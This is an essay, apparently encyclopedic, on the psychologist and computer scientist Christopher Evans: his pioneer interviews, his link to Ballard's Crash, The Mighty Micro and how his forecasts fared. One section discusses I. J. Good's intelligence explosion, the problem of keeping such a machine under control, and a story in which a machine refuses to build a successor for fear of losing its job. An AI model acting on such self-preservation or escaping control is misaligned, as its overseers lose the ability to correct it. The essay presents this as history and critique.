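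Jim Wilkinson and Donald Davies, Evans's superintendent, talked about the NPL's own early computers, Pilot ACE and ACE. In the rest of the first set, summarised in the Computer History Museum's *Pioneers of computing*, F. C. Williams and Tom Kilburn covered the Manchester machines, Andrew Booth his work at Birkbeck College in London, and Konrad Zuse the computers he had built in Germany in the 1930s and 1940s. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly described ENIAC, the American wartime machine, and Jay Forrester the invention of magnetic core memory. John Pinkerton spoke about the first office computer, at the catering firm J. Lyons. For the second set Evans interviewed Arthur Burks, Stanislaw Ulam, Harry Huskey, Ralph Slutz, Cuthbert Hurd, Grace Hopper, Arthur Porter and three men who had worked on Colossus, the codebreaking machine at Bletchley Park: the mathematician Max Newman and the engineers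 Tommy Flowers and Allen Coombs.

Colossus was only just emerging from official secrecy. At a conference in Los Alamos in June 1976, Coombs would not discuss its effect on the war and told his audience to buy a published book instead. The transcript, Computer History Museum's *Evening Session on COLOSSUS* (2017), records Evans asking how Max Newman had selected his staff and whether he had looked for "slightly freakish people", while others asked about radar and punched cards. The historian Brian Randell answered that one recruit, I. J. Good, thought the selectors liked people who were good at two things, such as mathematics and chess.

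The 1975 interview with Pinkerton gives a good idea of the series. Pinkerton had joined Lyons in 1948 as chief engineer for its computer project. The excerpts published as Evans's *Conversation* (1983) concentrate on how Pinkerton designed and built LEO I (Lyons Electronic Office). Lyons adapted the design for business from EDSAC, a computer that Maurice Wilkes had built at Cambridge for scientists. A scientist may want a long calculation on a few numbers, while a payroll needs short calculations on thousands of records, finished by payday.

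According to Anderson's *Prophets, Seers, and Pioneers* (2017), Evans liked to end his interviews by asking the pioneers how they would originally have expected computing to develop up to the mid-1970s, and then what they expected in the next ten or twenty years. Pinkerton answered the second question by looking at costs. He said that processing and storage had become much cheaper and would go on getting cheaper, but that communications had not, and labour was becoming more expensive. He therefore expected people to worry less about using every second of a processor's time and more about the cost of sending data. They would also want "direct personal access" to computing wherever they were.

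This was a good forecast of personal computers, made when many users still shared a large machine. Pinkerton's forecast for communications was less accurate. Davies, who knew that field better, told Evans that nearly available technology could multiply the capacity of long-distance lines by thousands, so the cost per digit could fall steeply. He admitted that he was ignoring political and organisational obstacles. Both answers may have been fair descriptions of 1975, since Pinkerton was going by actual prices and Davies by what engineers could build, but the technology turned out to be a better guide to the future than the prices. Other replies were less informative. Williams said that he wasn't really interested in computers. He had made one, and thought "one out of one was a good score". Coombs talked for about 1,500 words, mostly about machines that learn.

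Historians began using the tapes soon after Evans's death. Martin Campbell-Kelly, a historian of computing, received a 24-page transcript of the Pinkerton interview in July 1982, according to the Centre for Computing History's *76127 Pinkerton Interview for 'Pioneers of Computing'*. The *Annals of the History of Computing* printed excerpts from the interview the next year, and IEEE Computer Society's *John M. M. Pinkerton* lists them among the sources for Pinkerton's life. Anderson, who transcribed and annotated the series with the Science Museum, thinks Evans was more professional and more at ease with his subjects than the interviewers who succeeded him.

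Lean (2013), in *The Voice in the Machine*, cites Evans's series as an early example of computing history through interviews. He contrasts interviews on a particular topic with the British Library's longer life stories, which include more about daily work and surroundings. He also warns that historians should check any recollections against other evidence. Evans's tapes especially need such checking because the speakers recalled events from as much as forty years earlier. Most of them had designed machines, and Hopper, a programmer, was the only woman, so the series contains little about the operators and clerks who used computers every day. Wilkes's absence is surprising, given how much LEO drew on his work. Evans died before he could finish the series and may have meant to fill some of these gaps.

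### Broadcasting and the friendship with J. G. Ballard

Evans also interviewed brain scientists for *Brain Science Briefings*, a set of cassettes from the mid-1970s. His interviewees included the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the Nobel prize-winning physiologist John Eccles. On BBC radio he presented series about horror stories and about ideas in science fiction, both in 1971, and he edited two collections of horror stories. He was scientific adviser to *The Tomorrow People*, ITV's children's serial of 1973–79. Its heroes were telepathic teenagers, though Evans thought telepathy the dullest of the supposed paranormal powers. He was also a contributing editor of *Omni*, an American magazine that mixed popular science with science fiction.

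J. G. Ballard appeared in both radio series. He and Evans had met in 1967 and become close friends. Their first joint project was a play for the ICA that would reconstruct a car crash, with Evans as narrator and dummies by the artist Eduardo Paolozzi. They spent months on research, watching crash spectators and reading sales brochures and safety literature, and Evans worked briefly as a car salesman. In May 1968 he told the *Sunday Mirror* that the play was serious but also "a send-up of the whole business of motoring". Ballard wrote an eight-page outline, but the ICA seems never to have staged the play.

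The subject led Ballard to *Crash* (1973), a novel about people who are sexually excited by car accidents. He acknowledged that Evans was partly the model for Vaughan, its "hoodlum scientist". The publisher David Britton saw the likeness when Evans addressed a science fiction convention in a black biker's jacket and a denim shirt open to the waist. Evans resembled Vaughan mainly in appearance and charisma. He considered driving a waste of time and eventually gave up his car. Holliday thinks Evans may have led the research for the play and so influenced the novel's beginnings. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell which ideas were Evans's and which were Ballard's.

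Evans interviewed Ballard for *Penthouse* in 1979. In the excerpts reprinted in Afflictor's *I See The Future Developing In Just One Way*, Evans asks Ballard how he sees the future developing, much as he had asked the computer pioneers. Ballard answers that it will move towards the home, where everyone will have the equivalent of a television studio linked to computers. Cameras will record family life all day, and in the evening a computer will edit the footage into the household's own news. Evans suggests that people will leave such productions to professionals. Ballard replies that professionals dominate only while equipment is expensive or complicated, as the spread of cheap cameras had shown. Nearly all the ideas in these excerpts are Ballard's, but Evans's objection drew out the best argument for them.

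Two people who knew Evans described this habit of mind very differently. Edward Newman called him "not very creative" in 1981, but thought his abilities as a communicator "amounted to genius". Newman noted that Evans checked his understanding of other people's ideas by meeting and carefully questioning them. Moorcock thought Evans got on with Ballard mainly because Evans didn't argue. In a letter published in 2013, he wrote that Evans "absorbed Jimmy's ideas faithfully and handed them back to him", and he blamed Evans for encouraging Ballard's self-destructive side.

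Neither was neutral. Newman was writing for a memorial issue, and Moorcock was looking back more than thirty years at a friendship he thought had harmed Ballard. They agree that Evans was better at taking in other people's ideas than at producing his own, but disagree about how critical he was of what he took in. Moorcock may well have been right about some of the conversations with Ballard, but his account doesn't work as a general description of a man who spotted the unlabelled bars at Grenoble and went back three weeks later to guard them.

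## The Mighty Micro, Evans's death and the television series, 1979 and after

Evans had been talking about how computers would change ordinary life for at least ten years before he published a book about it. Holliday describes an evening in January 1969 when Evans and his wife visited the science fiction writer Brian Aldiss. The subject took up so much of the conversation that Aldiss built a book around it, *The Shape of Further Things* (1970). By 1978 Evans was attaching dates to his predictions, and the next year Gollancz published *The Mighty Micro: The Impact of the Computer Revolution*. An American edition, *The Micro Millennium*, followed in 1980.

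Evans drew on his *Pioneers of Computing* tapes for the history of the computer that takes up a good part of the book. The history supports an analogy with steam, which Jack Shafer sets out in *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, a review of the American edition in *Reason*. The steam engine had started the Industrial Revolution by giving people a cheap, portable source of power that multiplied the strength of their muscles. The microprocessor, a computer's central processing circuits on a single chip, would do the same for their brains. Price and size mattered as much as speed. A firm with a room-sized computer had to find enough work to justify it, but a chip that cost little and used hardly any electricity could go into a watch, a video game or a cruise missile.

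Evans thought nobody could stop this revolution, because anyone who held back would lose to competitors. In the television series he warned that "those who lag back will become steadily less competitive", like the countries that had missed the Industrial Revolution and stayed poor. Shafer agreed, writing that some unions would demand restrictions on robots but that industries around the world were already choosing microprocessors. This argument explains why a company or country would be reluctant to hold back alone, but it doesn't settle whether governments acting together could slow the revolution, or show that people would be better off.

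The comparison with steam also fits Evans's bolder forecasts less well. In Shafer's account, a microprocessor could take over any exactly defined task that needs no human judgement. Payrolls and much assembly-line work meet that condition, but diagnosing an illness or teaching a child mostly does not. Evans's forecasts about doctors and teachers therefore depended on programs that could do some of the judging, as well as on cheap chips.

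### Forecasts for the year 2000

Tasker Dunham's blog post *The Mighty Micro* (2017) lists four main predictions that Evans made in 1978 for the year 2000. The printed word would be virtually obsolete, computers would be starting to replace schools and teachers, coins and banknotes would have almost vanished, and artificial intelligence would have made dramatic advances. Evans was surer of the direction of these changes than of their speed, and allowed that they might take a decade or so longer, or come sooner.

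Evans made many more predictions in the book. He expected collision-proof cars that drove themselves, robots that mowed the lawn, doors that opened only to their owner's voice, a "wristwatch" that monitored the heart and blood pressure, and a flourishing computer games industry. According to the Centre for Computing History's *The Mighty Micro (1st Edition)*, he predicted that by 2001 an entire library would fit into the space of one book, and everyone would work 20 hours a week and retire at fifty. Dunham writes that Evans also predicted regular electronic referendums, that the professions would lose influence, and that cities would empty as more people worked from home. He expected communism to fall once people in poorer societies understood how much they were missing.

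According to the back cover of the American paperback, reprinted in Gizmodo's *The Micro Millennium (1979)*, doctors would have a pocket-sized diagnostic aid "containing all relevant information". Evans knew this field from his own computer interviews with patients. In *In love with a computer* (1981), a review for the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, Naylor Hillary highlights his question of whether the public would accept that a medical computer was at least as reliable as a "real" doctor.

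On the whole Evans welcomed all this and thought people should join the revolution. He imagined that they would spend their new leisure on art, science and philosophy, which Dunham considers naive. Darren D'Addario (2013), in *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway*, a post about the television series, found two more over-optimistic predictions there, that theft would end when paper money disappeared and that powerful technology would make war unappealing. Evans did expect some people to have trouble adjusting. The series acknowledged that robots would make people uneasy about their jobs. In the book he wrote that playing against computers could become an obsession, and that university doctors were reporting introverted students who had formed emotional attachments to the machines. He suggested that this syndrome might become more common.

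### The ultra-intelligent machine

Evans also expected machines eventually to have powers far greater than our own. The idea of an ultra-intelligent machine came from I. J. Good, a statistician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

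Good argued from this definition that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultra-intelligent machine would be better at it than any person. Since people had designed that machine, it ought to be able to design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

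The definition implies that the machine would be the better designer, but the explosion also requires that improvements not become much harder to find as the easy ones run out, and that each new machine not take too long or cost too much to build. In 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good accepted that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought that if engineers could build it at all, they could probably reach ultra-intelligence for double the money. Double was a guess, but even if it was several times too low, Bowden's objection would be much weaker against an ultra-intelligent machine, because nobody can produce an ultra-intelligent person that way.

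Another writer had valued the economist J. M. Keynes at no less than £100,000 million to the world. Good multiplied this by a million to estimate the machine's value, called the result a "megakeynes" and added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make people redundant. He also asked whether it could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle it once it was obsolete. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected such a machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

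Good predicted the machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network and learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. Until it existed, he thought, the best intellectual work might come from people and computers in very close partnership. He expected the results to be impressive enough by about 1980 to attract large grants. Evans, who worked on man-computer interaction, published his book just before then.

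Evans seems to have shared Good's hopes for what such machines could do for people. The American paperback advertised "ultra-informed machines programmed to solve world problems", although the wording is the publisher's. In "The Dreams of the Computer", an earlier piece in his anthology *Mind in Chains*, he deliberately misprograms a computer until it has a nervous breakdown and hallucinates, according to The Independent's *Forgotten authors No.51*.

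Hillary reports that Evans wonders, in his final reflections in *The Mighty Micro*, whether super-intelligent computers might find a very advanced intelligence unpleasant to have and decide to limit their own development. Good had addressed a similar idea from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This answers the machine's fear of being replaced, but it doesn't apply to Evans's machine, which would not want to become more intelligent by any means.

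Evans's suggestion is still a weak safeguard. It assumes that computers would have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, and that greater intelligence would make those experiences worse. Every machine able to improve itself would have to decide to stop, since a single one that enjoyed being clever could continue. By the time the machines stopped, they would already be far more intelligent than people, so the problem of control that Good had raised would remain.

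### Illness, death and the television series

While the book was reaching the shops, Evans was turning it into six television programmes for ATV, an ITV company. D'Addario writes that he already had cancer as he filmed them. He died on 10 October 1979, aged 48. Personal Computer World reported in November that he had died "following a period of indifferent health", just as the series was about to bring him a much wider audience.

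A strike kept almost all of ITV off the air from August until 24 October, and the series began five days later. ATV may have had to postpone it, but the dates alone can't establish that. Video Detective lists the six programmes, shown on consecutive Mondays: "The Coming of the Microprocessor" (29 October), "Of Machines and Memory" (5 November), "The Political Revolution" (12 November), "The Introverted Society" (19 November), "The Intelligent Machine" (26 November) and "All Our Tomorrows" (3 December). Off-air recordings in London's Screen Archives confirm the dates of the first programme, on *The Mighty Micro Part 1*, and the fifth, on another tape.

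Accounts differ slightly on how much Evans had finished. *Christopher Evans (computer scientist)*, an encyclopedia article, says that he scripted and presented a six-part series, and Holliday says that he filmed it shortly before he died. D'Addario, who watched all six parts, says that Evans died before it was complete and that the producer, Lawrence Moore, and his guests handled the finale. D'Addario's account is more specific and fits the cast list, which credits Moore with an introduction and a tribute as well as the production. Most likely Evans presented the first five programmes and Moore made the sixth without him.

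The opening programme ran for 28 minutes. *The Mighty Micro*, a record at the New Zealand archive Ngā Taonga, describes a history that runs from counting and early mechanical calculators to the replacement of valves by transistors, which engineers could shrink and place on silicon chips. Actors played a millionaire, a chauffeur and the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage. Later programmes covered shopping and working from home by computer, and "The Introverted Society" showed a prototype that reminded D'Addario of a Kindle. "The Intelligent Machine" was devoted to the subject of Good's paper.

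Good took part in the final discussion, along with James Martin, an expert on databases and telecommunications, Tom Stonier, professor of science and society at Bradford University, and Barrie Sherman. They talked about the promise and problems of the future, and D'Addario thought in 2013 that they might have just read that year's newspapers. Sherman was research director of a union for scientific, technical and managerial staff, whose members did the kind of skilled work that Evans expected computers to take over. *The Collapse of Work* (1979), which Sherman had just written with the union's leader, Clive Jenkins, warned that the new technology would cause mass unemployment. The same machines could shorten everyone's working week to 20 hours or put some people out of work altogether.

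### Reviews, a revised edition and memorials

Ballard chose *The Mighty Micro* for the *Guardian*'s Christmas reading feature on 13 December, ten days after the last programme. He recalled Evans by the Thames, "outlining the invisible technologies already hard at work remaking our lives". Shafer also recommended the book in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, and found in it the hope that businesses using microprocessors might win customers away from state-run postal services and schools.

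The technology moved so quickly that the publishers wanted a new edition within a year. Robin Webster completed the revision, and Coronet published it as a paperback in 1980. The subtitle now referred to the "micro-chip revolution", according to SF Encyclopedia's *Evans, Christopher*. Hillary thought that this version was already becoming outdated too, and noted that computers could improve the English of his review and might soon write tolerable reviews themselves. He didn't count this against Evans, because he said Evans's chief message was that developments would be rapid and sometimes impossible to foresee. That standard is generous to a forecaster, since almost any surprise would count in his favour, and Evans's predictions with dates attached are a fairer test.

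In January 1980 *Personal Computer World* printed a tribute to Evans by Malcolm Peltu, "The Mighty Micro Man". The *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies* devoted an issue to him in 1981, with recollections by former colleagues, papers based on internal NPL reports he had co-written, and articles on research he had started or influenced. Arthur C. Clarke gave a lecture in his memory at the Royal Institution. The Brain Research Association, which Evans had helped to found and served as organising secretary, held a series of memorial lectures. Ballard later based Dr Richard Sutherland, a psychologist in the novel *The Kindness of Women*, on him.

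### The forecasts and the record

Evans's prediction about storage came true on time. By 2001 a laptop's hard disk, smaller than a paperback, could hold 20 gigabytes, enough for the plain text of about 40,000 ordinary books at roughly half a megabyte each. Communism in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union collapsed between 1989 and 1991, well before his deadline, but his explanation is only partly convincing. Many people there did know that the West was richer, but they had learned it from television and visitors more than from microprocessors, and China's Communist government has survived the spread of computers.

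Cash and print lasted longer than Evans expected. In 2000 people in Britain still paid for most things with notes and coins, and his prediction would have failed even with the extra decade he allowed himself. Cash had fallen to about one payment in ten by the mid-2020s. Printed books are still widely sold, though Dunham fairly argues that print no longer predominates.

The 20-hour week was his worst prediction. Full-time workers in Britain still average roughly 36 or 37 hours, and in 2026 the state pension age began to rise from 66 to 67. Dunham believes computers could already have reduced working hours a good deal, and suggests why they haven't. If everyone could live on 20 hours' work, some people would take a second job to afford a better house or private schooling. House prices would rise, those with one job would fall behind, and most people would end up working more again. Computers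 also created work by letting organisations measure and administer things they had once left alone. Evans seems to have assumed that higher productivity would naturally lead to shorter hours, but people can just as well take the gain as income, or it can go to someone else.

Self-driving cars arrived about 25 years later than he forecast. They are now in commercial service in American cities, but they are still not "collision-proof".

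Computers have begun to take over some of a doctor's routine work, but well after 2000. Utah, for example, has a pilot scheme in which an AI system renews prescriptions for common medicines. This is close to Shafer's description of work that can be defined exactly, since a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

Evans did not predict the internet, which is strange given that his own superintendent, Donald Davies, had proposed packet switching. He expected electronic communication to reach people through "the family television set". Because he did not foresee a network that anyone could publish on, he had little reason to think about the social problems that came with it, such as fake news.

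He was also too early about artificial intelligence. Dunham wrote in 2017 that machines of superhuman intelligence might be "as far away as ever", which is no longer a reasonable view. AI systems now help to build their successors, a first stage of the process Good described. But to meet Good's definition of ultra-intelligent, a machine must far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, not only at designing machines.
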